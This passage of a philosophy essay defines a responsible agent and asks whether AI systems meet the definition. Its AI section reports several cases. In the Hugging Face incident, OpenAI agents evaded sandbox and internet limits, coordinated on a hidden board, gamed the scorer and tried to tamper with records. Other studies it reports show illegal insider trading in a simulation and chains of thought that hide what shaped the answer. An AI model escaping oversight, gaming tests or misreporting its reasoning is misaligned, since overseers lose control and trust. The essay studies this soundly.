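One motive for this view is that companies can also create a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit concludes that the company itself should have been held responsible. List cautions that wanting to blame something does not make it blameworthy, since otherwise even a hurricane could be blameworthy.

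The three conditions are sensible but leave "control" rather vague. The sixteen-year-old outside the petrol station knew that robbery was wrong, and nobody forced him to hold the door. But it is unclear how much control he had with three friends watching, or how anyone could find out.

### Changing the reasons

In *Precis of My Way*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2010) gives a more precise account of control. He imagines steering his car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have made the car go left, but he still guided it to the right. Fischer calls this guidance control and argues that it is the only kind of control responsibility requires. He would not have had it if a seizure had made him jerk the wheel.

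One objection is that the driver could at least have *tried* to turn left. Fischer answers with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose somebody is monitoring the driver's brain and will intervene if he shows any inclination to turn left. He shows none, so nobody intervenes, and he seems just as responsible for turning right as he would be if nobody were monitoring him. Critics say some small alternative always remains, such as the first flicker of an inclination. Fischer replies that a flicker is too slight to be what makes somebody responsible.

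If that is correct, we should look at how the agent actually came to act. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012, a chapter of a book first published in 1998), Fischer and Ravizza say roughly that people have guidance control of an action when it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean a way of coming to act, such as thinking it over.

We can test whether an agent's way of deciding responds to reasons by keeping it fixed, changing the reasons, and seeing whether the act changes. Suppose a bookkeeper, sober and alone, thinks for a while and then takes £200 from the till. If she would have left the money had she known that it was for a colleague's funeral, or that the owner would count it that night, then her way of deciding responds to reasons. An electric current through her brain could also have stopped her, but that wouldn't show that she responds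 to reasons, because she would no longer have been deciding in the same way.

The test involves receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. To illustrate the difference, an invented example uses ten versions of a situation, each with a different good reason not to commit a crime.

| | Reasons present | Reasons recognised | Reasons acted on |
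|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-year-old, calm and alone | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| The same boy, with friends in the car | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Man with a delusion about his neighbour | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The boy's friends halve the number of reasons he acts on without affecting his receptivity. The delusional man acts on every reason he recognises, but he recognises hardly any. If a neighbour had shown him that the air was clean, he would have decided that the neighbour was part of the plot.

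Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, but need only act on a good reason in at least one possible situation. They argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", so anyone who can act on one good reason can act on others. On this view, the boy in the car has enough control, because he acts on four good reasons.

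That standard seems too low. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a man who has stayed home for ten years because he fears going outdoors. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run outside if his house were on fire. It would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding just because he would leave to escape a fire. Fischer could say that the fire would make the man act in a different way, but that reply depends heavily on how we distinguish ways of acting. Fischer admits that many philosophers reject the claim that if someone can react to one reason to act differently, he can react to any such reason. He says he could give up this claim without losing his main conclusions.

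Receptivity may not be a single ability either. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy suggests at least two systems for recognising reasons, and probably two for acting on them. A swindler might notice the slightest sign that his victim is becoming suspicious, but not see her distress as a reason to stop. He would look highly responsive if we changed only the chance of getting caught, so the test has to change moral reasons separately from selfish ones.

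### Building the definition

In the bookkeeper's case, there is somebody to ask about the money. When a crowd leaving a stadium crushes a barrier, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the people in it had no common plan and the crowd no longer exists the next morning. A definition therefore needs an identifiable bearer of responsibility that persists from the act until blame is assigned. This is rarely in doubt for a human being. A company can persist after all its staff have left, as long as its organisation, records and commitments continue, but its owners can also wind it up before anyone complains.

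The acts must also be the agent's own. A driver whose seizure turns the wheel has caused a collision, but has not acted. Companies are a harder case because they can act only through people. Even so, "the company decided" may mean more than that those people decided, because, as List points out, a group can sometimes reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a ferry company's three directors vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether warning lights on the doors would work and whether the company can afford them. The company will fit the lights if a majority votes yes on each question.

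| | Serious danger? | Would they work? | Affordable? | Fit the lights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director thinks fitting the lights would be a mistake, but the company's procedure commits it to fitting them. The decision comes from the way the company combines its directors' views, so there is a good case for calling it the company's own. The directors can still be blamed for their parts in a decision. List would hold people responsible for carrying out a group's acts, authorising them or designing the organisation, but he sees no reason why their shares of responsibility must always add up to the whole responsibility.

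The definition must also require that the agent can recognise the relevant norms and see when they apply. A fox acts on its own account but cannot do this. An agent can behave as a norm requires without understanding it. Semler (2025), in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the example of a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him. He would refuse to share if that got him more playtime, and he does not yet have any idea of fairness.

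A responsible agent must be able to recognise norms, but need not succeed every time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute about whether people must be aware that an act is wrong to be blameworthy for it, or whether the capacity to become aware is enough. Suppose a nurse injects the wrong drug because he was chatting and did not read the label. He did not know he was doing anything wrong, but he could easily have known. If blame always required awareness, people could avoid blame by not paying attention.

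The boy outside the petrol station recognises the norm against robbery, so a responsible agent must also be able to control his conduct by such norms under pressure. A fair standard is the pressure that ordinarily comes with the activity. A driver, for example, has to cope with impatient passengers but need not stay calm with a wasp inside his shirt. Self-control alone is not enough, since the swindler has excellent self-control but uses it only for his own benefit.

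Even someone with all these abilities needs a fair chance to use them, which Brink calls situational control. The bank manager who opened the vault to save her daughter lacked that chance. List mentions people trapped where they cannot get the information they need. These people are still responsible agents. The bank manager, for example, could still answer for being rude to a customer that morning. The definition should therefore treat a fair chance as a condition on responsibility for a particular act.

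The agent must also be able to answer for its conduct and correct it. Imagine a clerk who has memorized a rulebook and always follows it. A widow shows him that one of the rules has cost her a pension she was entitled to. He can only read the rule out again, and cannot understand that she is objecting to it. We might want to change the rulebook or replace the clerk, but there would be little point in reproaching him.

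This requirement should not be too strict, because many decent people explain themselves badly. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he has grown up believing that he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to the real moral reasons without knowing it. Semler accepts this but denies that Huck is morally responsible, because Huck does not understand why he is right. That seems too demanding. Huck could say that Jim had been good to him and trusted him, which is a good answer even if Huck thinks it is a poor one. The agent also does not have to be able to answer today. A stroke may make it pointless to question an embezzler, but it does not change how responsible he was for the theft.

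Responsibility also varies with the domain. A nurse with a gambling addiction may be reliable with her patients' medicines but have very little control in a casino, so it would be misleading to call her "a responsible agent" without saying for what. Responsibility also comes in degrees, because a person can have the relevant abilities in part, as Brink's account of young offenders assumes. A court may still need a yes-or-no answer, but then it has to choose a threshold that suits the purpose. The threshold for reproaching a child can be much lower than the threshold for sending him to prison.

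Finally, a usable definition must let outsiders check whether an agent meets it, so its requirements must make an observable difference. Observers can change the reasons, as with the bookkeeper. They can also compare how the agent behaves when it thinks it is being watched and when it thinks it isn't, present an objection it has not heard before, and see whether its later conduct fits its answers. Being testable is not part of what makes anyone responsible, since a murderer on a desert island is responsible even if nobody ever finds out. List makes a similar distinction about agency. He thinks that being able to explain something's behaviour by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but not what makes it one.

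Hart's sea captain makes one more clause necessary. When his ship sank he was too drunk to judge or control anything, but nobody would excuse him for that, because he had chosen to drink. Putting all this together gives the following definition:

> A responsible agent in some area of conduct is one that can be identified, remains the same agent from the time it acts to the time it is blamed, acts on its own account, can recognise the norms that apply and follow them under ordinary pressure, and can answer for its conduct and correct it. It is responsible for a particular act to the degree that it had these abilities at the time, or had knowingly given them up, and had a fair chance to use them.

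### What if somebody else designed the agent's values?

The phrase "on its own account" is the hardest part of the definition, because everyone gets their first values from other people. If a daughter can be responsible for the honesty her parents instilled in her, it is not obvious why she would be less responsible if somebody had designed her to be honest.

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) proposes a strict test of responsibility that can apply to anything that follows rules. If all of an agent's rules trace back, directly or through intermediate suppliers, to human beings outside the system, the agent deserves no praise or blame, and those human beings bear all the responsibility. A mousetrap is the simplest example. An agent that changes its own rules also deserves no praise or blame if it does so by a fixed method that somebody else gave it.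 The article cites Aristotle as a precedent. He called an act compulsory if its "moving principle" is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off.

The article counts a sane adult as one of the suppliers of her own rules, to avoid excusing everybody. This needs an argument, because although she may have revised what her parents taught her, she did so with habits of thought that she owes to her genes, parents and teachers. If revising her values makes her a supplier, it should do the same for a woman whose parents had picked her character from a clinic's catalogue. Both women contribute something when they weigh reasons, unlike the man in the wind.

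The best-known argument on the other side is the American philosopher Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument. In each of its four cases, a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over in a way that passes tests like Fischer and Ravizza's.

1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain to produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the killing.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, with the killing as the eventual result.
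3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Most people think Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to change the verdict, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. If our own acts have causes like those in Case 4, nobody deserves blame for anything.

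Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where his designers did all their work at the start of his life, but not in Case 1, where they manipulate him directly, because in Case 1 the way Plum decides is not his own. On Fischer's account, people make a way of deciding their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which someone under secret mind control has not done. Taking responsibility mostly means coming to see oneself and the effects of one's choices in a certain way.

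An obvious objection is that designers who can give Plum selfish values could also give him the beliefs by which he takes responsibility for those values. Fischer concedes that this part of his theory has convinced few of his critics, and says he could drop it if he had to.

The two cases also differ in who would be answering our objections. If the neuroscientists in Case 1 are still adjusting Plum's thoughts, his reply depends on them, and reasoning with him is an indirect way of reasoning with them. In Case 2 they have left, and he will respond to new reasons, or fail to, without their intervention. This distinction works less well if the neuroscientists in Case 1 intervene once and then leave him alone. Perhaps he would then become responsible gradually as he lived with his new values, which Morse's argument about Patty Hearst would suggest.

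People who distrust design can point to real differences between it and upbringing. Parents rarely get exactly the child they want, because a child has a temperament they did not choose, meets teachers and friends who disagree with them, and may reject their values as a teenager. Designers might shape an agent far more precisely, and might give it values that serve their own interests. The neuroscientists in Case 2 even intended the killing, whereas hardly any parents intend their child to kill.

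These differences certainly increase the designers' own responsibility, but they do not clearly reduce the agent's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. When a man hires a killer, we blame both fully. List compares designers with parents, who do not normally answer for what their grown-up children do, and says that how much anyone else is responsible for an agent's conduct varies from case to case. The comparison is fair for parents who did their best, but too generous to designers who deliberately chose a harmful aim.

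The manipulation argument also cannot show that designed agents are *less* responsible than the rest of us. If its steps are sound, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Anyone who wants to excuse only designed agents has to reject the step from Case 2 to Case 3, and explain why Plum is excused if a laboratory shaped him but not if a brutal family did. This is difficult because many people would also excuse JoJo, the dictator's son, although nobody tampered with his brain.

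JoJo's example suggests that responsibility depends on whether a value is open to correction. Suppose two women each return a lost wallet because they think its owner will need it. One learned honesty from her grandmother, and the other got it from the clinic's catalogue. If both would listen to a good argument for keeping the wallet and reject a bad one, it is hard to see why only the first should get credit. But suppose the clinic had also made the second woman obey its director without question. She might be responsible for returning wallets but not for anything she does on his orders, because she could not respond to any reason against them.

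So an agent designed by others can still be responsible, unless the design makes a value unresponsive to reasons or the designers continue to control the agent. This conclusion requires rejecting some step in Pereboom's argument, and philosophers disagree about which one. Those who accept the argument can still use the definition to decide whom it makes sense to question, warn and reason with, but not to decide who *deserves* to suffer.

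### Acting wrongly without deserving blame

Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, is a grown man with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals, and eventually a woman, without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done something bad. Many readers would say he did wrong but wouldn't blame him.

Semler uses Lennie and other examples to distinguish two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, which requires being able to act intentionally and having some moral concepts. A responsible moral agent can also deserve praise or blame, which requires responding to moral reasons and understanding why they matter. A lion, like the fox in the henhouse, is neither. Children, Lennie and, on one plausible description, psychopaths can act wrongly but are not accountable for it.

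Semler argues that responsibility has degrees but being open to moral evaluation does not, so these people can't be described simply as having a low degree of responsibility. An act can be partly wrong, but it makes no sense to say that someone is partly the kind of being whose acts can be wrong. She also points out that we ordinarily separate wrongness from blame. A man who steals a colleague's dog under threat does wrong, although he is not to blame.

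That example shows that a wrong *act* can be blameless, but the man is normally an accountable adult, so it does not show that some *agents* are never to blame for the wrong they do. Lennie is better evidence that such agents exist. Another objection is that when we tell a small child she has done something wrong, we are only teaching her to behave. Semler answers that we also say that children who will never hear us have done wrong, and we say it of psychopaths whom we do not expect to improve.

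The distinction is useful because it explains how a victim can have a real complaint when nobody is to blame. On our definition, an agent can do wrong if it acts on its own account and has a basic grasp of moral norms, but it can deserve blame only if it also has the other abilities. Semler goes too far, though, in putting all children on one side of this distinction. A fifteen-year-old who spreads a cruel lie about a classmate usually understands quite well why it was cruel, and the classmate would be right to resent it. The fifteen-year-old is partly accountable, and will be more so at eighteen.

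### Five cases

The table applies the definition to five cases. The entries are the author's own judgments, not findings from the works discussed above.

| | Ten-year-old who steals a bicycle | Sixteen-year-old who helps in a robbery | Man who commits arson while delusional | Ferry company with poor safety procedures | Dog that bites a postman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists from act to blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless its owners wind it up | Yes |
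| Acts on its own account | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, when its procedures produce the act | Yes |
| Recognises the norms | Mostly | Yes | Not as they applied that night | Yes, if warnings reach people who can judge them | No |
| Keeps to them under pressure | Partly | Partly | No | Badly | No |
| Had a fair chance | Usually | Yes | No, because of the delusion | Yes | Does not arise |
| Can answer and correct itself | Partly | Yes | Not at the time | Yes, if it can change its procedures | No |
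| Verdict | Partly responsible | Largely responsible | Not responsible for the fire | Probably responsible | Not responsible |

The result for the ten-year-old is doubtful mainly because "partly" is so broad. Calling him partly responsible supports asking him why he took the bicycle and making him return it, but a legislator cannot use it to decide whether to let a court convict him.

The verdict on the sixteen-year-old depends on what counts as ordinary pressure. Pressure from friends in a car is ordinary at sixteen, which counts against him. But if most boys his age would have given in, it seems unfair to hold him to a standard that an adult can meet far more easily.

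The arsonist may have known that burning houses is wrong, but his delusion kept him from seeing that the norm applied to his own fire. The definition therefore requires more than knowing a list of rules. If he had deliberately stopped taking his medication, knowing what would happen, he might be partly responsible under the clause about giving up one's abilities.

The dog is the clearest case, although a well-trained dog can resist a sausage for longer than many children. A dog that cringes when its owner comes home may be afraid rather than guilty. A few philosophers think some animals have simple moral concepts. If they are right about dogs, a dog could perhaps do wrong in Semler's sense, but it still could not understand an objection and answer it.

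The company is the hardest case. If its procedures are so bad that warnings never reach anyone who could act on them, it fails the requirements for recognising and following norms. The definition would then excuse the worst-run companies. The clause about giving up abilities helps if the company once had decent procedures and dropped them to save money. If it never had any, the blame falls on the people who set it up and ran it. List would deal with this in advance by letting powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible.

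Some philosophers deny that even a well-run company can be morally responsible. They may argue that it responds to reasons only because its employees do. List replies that how a company responds to reasons does not matter, as long as the company as a whole does so. That seems right about answering for mistakes and correcting them. It is less convincing about blame, because people who resent a wrongdoer usually want him to feel guilty, and a company cannot feel anything. Anyone who thinks blame is pointless without the possibility of guilt should add a capacity for guilt to the definition, which a company would then fail to meet.

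## Do present AI systems meet the definition?

No AI system in use in late 2026 clearly meets the definition of a responsible agent, although some meet parts of it. The best candidates are AI agents built on large language models. Developers train these models to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, then reward them for good answers and successful actions. The models can discuss right and wrong fluently, but there is much less evidence that they apply norms consistently, keep to them when a task is difficult, or give their real reasons afterwards.

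### Which thing would be blamed?

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop blames "the AI" for corrupting her order book. She could mean at least four things.

| Candidate | What it is | Does it last until someone blames it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained program that many customers share | Yes, until the developer changes or withdraws it |
| The running copy | The model at work on one task | Often not, because it stops when the task ends |
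| The agent | The model together with its instructions, tools, memory and settings | As long as the operator leaves the set-up alone |
| The company | The developer, or the firm that uses the agent | Normally yes |

The running copy that did the damage may no longer exist by the time the owner complains. The model still exists, but its other copies may have done only harmless work that day, such as correcting spelling. Blaming the model for what one copy did is a little like blaming a woman for what her twin did, except that the copies have identical dispositions.

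The agent seems the best of the three software candidates, because its set-up affects what it does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes a simulated stockbroking job in which a model can trade illegally on inside information. The researchers varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and in 53.3 per cent at a middle setting. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. An operator could therefore make one agent ten times as likely to trade illegally by changing its temperature, and it would be odd to blame the model alone for the result.

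The agent must also act on its own account. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives and limits come from human design and use. That describes present AI agents well, but it doesn't settle whether they act on their own account, since values designed by somebody else can still be an agent's own if the agent can revise them in response to reasons.

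How open they are may depend on the topic. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's publications about its AI model Claude, finds that the company allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse harmful requests, but classifies some other disagreement as misalignment. Anthropic also makes judgments earlier, when it chooses principles, training labels and thresholds. Claude is somewhat like the woman whom the clinic made both honest and obedient to its director, so Claude could be responsible in some matters and not in others.

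### Why good answers may not show moral competence

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a road-map in *Nature* for finding out whether language models produce morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter morally. They call this moral competence and distinguish it from moral performance, which is producing such answers for any reason. For example, a student who has seen the answer key can get full marks in an ethics exam without understanding ethics.

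UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, gives two reasons why the group thinks existing tests cannot show competence. The first is that models are trained on nearly everything on the internet, including the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so testers need cases that are not in any model's training data. The second is that models are brittle. In one study, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply in their own words.

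Competence also requires telling relevant details from irrelevant ones. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant kind changes the answer. Finally, moral norms differ between cultures, and the group doubts that any clever test can remove this difficulty. Co-author Joshua May does not believe that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

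Most existing tests do little of this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers and found that the tests mainly check whether a model agrees with human verdicts on tidy, ready-made cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better than lay people on such cases, but several did worse than people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

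### Five ways to word the same dilemma

Libert and colleagues tested nine models using the road-map's recommended method, changing details that should not matter and then details that should. They wrote three dilemmas in which an AI agent must act or hold back. In one, the agent monitors a chemical plant where a leak is developing, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, the agent is supposed to find customers who need a better plan, and is dealing with a confused elderly woman who has already refused an upgrade because she can't afford it. In the third, a financial company's customer wants a direct answer about how the company uses data, but the agent's instructions are to send a link.

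Each dilemma had five wordings with the same moral content and five levels of severity. The price of the upgrade, for example, ranged from a trivial fee to half the woman's pension. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. They also ran versions in which everyone concerned, including those in authority, agreed on what the agent should do.

From the results they calculated four scores:

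- Stability measures whether the wording leaves the choice unchanged.
- Monotonicity measures whether the choice moves in one direction, or stays put, as the stakes rise.
- Decisiveness measures how far the choice is from a coin toss.
- Pareto viability measures whether the agent takes the option that everyone agrees on.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A hypothetical agent that acts in 30 per cent of runs at every level has a decisiveness of 1 − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.16. If it takes the agreed option 80 per cent of the time, its Pareto viability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With a stability of 0.9 and a monotonicity of 1, its overall score is (0.9 × 1 × 0.16 × 0.6)^¼ ≈ 0.54.

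These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade | Average | Largest swing from rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

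Given identical facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, a swing of 99 points. Eight of the nine models had a swing of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. A model that did well on one dilemma could do badly on another, as Gemini did.

In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost next to nothing, and in 2 per cent when it cost half the woman's pension. The test of changing the reasons is meant to detect this pattern. So the model responds to a morally relevant fact, but also to morally irrelevant wording.

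In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse, to test whether each model's answers fitted a single ranking. A model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than desecrating a church, should not judge desecration worse than cruelty, because no ranking could explain all three choices. The answers fitted a ranking at least loosely in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but in only 8 did the model choose in line with one at least nine times in ten.

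Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, physical harm fell from the worst of seven kinds of wrong to the second least bad. But when the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models seemed to share a sensible moral hierarchy, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, none of the model's separate sets of choices matched that hierarchy. Averaging can therefore make a model appear to have settled values when it doesn't.

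Neither experiment is conclusive. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and that reasoning can change a model's answer. They also note that the order of the options can reverse people's moral choices too. Libert and colleagues used only three scripted dilemmas, and OpenAI had released a newer model than GPT-5.4 by the time they published.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested whether eight models could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation when irrelevant material surrounded them. The extra material changed how many features the models listed but hardly changed what the features meant. This is compatible with the earlier evidence if models notice what matters more reliably than they weigh it. A person who lists all the right considerations and then tosses a coin has only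 partly recognised the norms, and the same seems true of the models.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They left one another messages on an improvised message board and gained access to outside systems to look for help with their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do this.

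Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises them in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, including by trying to tamper with records. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, so the inquiry was less independent than a police investigation would be.

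The agents' conduct is strong evidence about control. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, so the trouble came mostly from tasks that may have been impossible. A student who cannot answer an exam question is under similar pressure, and we expect her to leave it blank rather than break into the examiner's office. AI agents routinely face difficult tasks, so a responsible agent has to keep to the rules under this sort of pressure.

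The days of unauthorised activity also did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

It is less clear whether the agents had a fair chance to behave better. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up among the causes. It also found that attempts to get round restrictions had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced them. If a father rewards his son for years for successful cheating, the father is largely to blame when the boy cheats at school. The boy may still be partly responsible if he can see what is wrong with cheating and could stop.

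### Did the agents recognise that they were breaking a rule?

The first reports suggested they did not. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents might not have regarded their work as cheating, and were just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion thought the agent he observed was exploring what it could do, not trying to break anything.

In August, OpenAI published parts of the agents' chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. One agent wrote that the group was attacking a third party, possibly outside the intended scope. It added, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then, "Yet goal solution." Another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. One of the others then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could be manipulated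 into accepting one another's goals. At least one agent judged another's actions malicious and refused to take part.

If these passages reflect what produced the behaviour, some agents recognised the rule and broke it anyway. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they were receptive to the reason against the attack but did not react to it. That would make their conduct worse than an innocent mistake, just as a boy who knows that he is stealing is more to blame than one who takes the wrong bicycle by accident. One agent's refusal suggests that following the rule was possible. But if that agent ran on a different model or received different messages, its refusal is weak evidence of what the others could have done.

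The passages may instead be words that people often write in such situations, with little influence on what the agents did next. In that case they are poor evidence that the agents recognised the rule, and we can say only that the agents behaved as if it did not matter. Either way, the agents fall short of the definition, because they either recognised the rule and failed to follow it under ordinary pressure, or failed at the earlier step of recognising it.

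The difference still matters, because an agent that recognises a norm and could have followed it is a much better candidate for blame than one that never noticed it. When people cannot tell which kind of agent they have, they should be reluctant to blame it. The old English rule about children aged seven to thirteen took this approach by requiring evidence of guilty knowledge beyond the act itself. But such doubt is no reason to let an agent keep its internet access, since removing it is a precaution and not a punishment.

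The doubt does not excuse the company either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed. They fixed some flaws and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. A badly run ferry company fails in the same way when warnings never reach anyone who can judge them.

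OpenAI had also deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. In its technical report, the company concludes that its product safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It has since explained what happened, withdrawn the main model from use, delayed some training and promised closer monitoring. Whether this is enough is debatable, but the company persists, can answer objections and can change its own procedures, so it meets much more of the definition than its agents do.

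### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

Müller wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an AI system would need far more moral autonomy than anyone then attributed to such systems to explain its reasoning. Chatbots now give fluent explanations of their answers when asked. But an explanation helps to hold the system responsible only if it is related to why the system gave that answer.

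A 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into multiple-choice questions to test whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the experiment shows that a sensible-looking chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

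Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews a more direct test, in which a researcher inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and checked whether the model reported it. The models had some awareness of their own internal states, but it was limited and very unreliable. In other experiments, a model trained to behave in a particular way, such as taking risks, could describe this tendency when asked. However, Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' stated values did not predict their later judgments.

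People are often wrong about their own motives too. A manager may sincerely believe he rejected an applicant for her lack of experience when the real reason was her accent. We still treat him as answerable, partly because we can confront him with other evidence, such as the inexperienced man he hired the week before, and he may change how he hires. An AI agent's explanations should meet the same standard, which is demanding but does not require perfect self-knowledge.

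The chain of thought can meet part of this standard. OpenAI's investigators used it to work out why the agents continued after they had the answers. The explanation they found concerned what the scoring program would check, and it fits what the agents did. The chain of thought can therefore help explain the agents' conduct, even though it doesn't fully record the causes.

AI agents do worse at correcting themselves. In the version of the data dilemma where everyone agreed, the legal department said that the company's internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on giving her the details from those documents. GPT-5.4 always took the agreed option in this dilemma, although it was erratic when people disagreed, so accepting a correction is evidently a different ability from being consistent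 beforehand.

A correction also has to last. If a customer persuades an AI agent that it has treated her unfairly, it may apologise and behave well for the rest of the conversation, but the next customer may get a new copy with no record of the exchange. Developers can make a lasting change by retraining the model, but then the developers are correcting the agent. An agent with a memory could in principle preserve its own corrections. The agents in July used their message board to keep discoveries from one task to the next, but the discoveries OpenAI describes were mostly useful for breaking in.

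### Does responsibility require an inner life?

Many people would say that all this evidence is irrelevant because a computer program has no inner life. The American philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma made the case in a 2009 article, arguing that the usual conditions for moral agency, such as choosing freely and understanding right and wrong, all presuppose consciousness. On his view, deliberating partly means being aware of one's options. Reward and punishment also presuppose consciousness, because nothing can be pleasant or unpleasant for a being that feels nothing. He concluded that whether a machine can be a moral agent depends on whether it can be conscious.

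Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended the opposite conclusion in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count it as a *moral* agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. The trucking firm's agent could easily qualify, whether or not it has mental states.

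The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which means being the source of a good or bad action, from responsibility in the sense that involves blame. They think a harmful artificial agent should be modified, disconnected or deleted, but they do not claim that it deserves to suffer. Himma could accept nearly all of this and still refuse to call the system a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders also use "accountable" in almost the opposite sense to Watson, who thinks accountability is what makes resentment fair. Floridi and Sanders's best argument is practical. A hospital that discovers its software is harming patients can't wait for a theory of consciousness before judging the software's conduct and stopping it.

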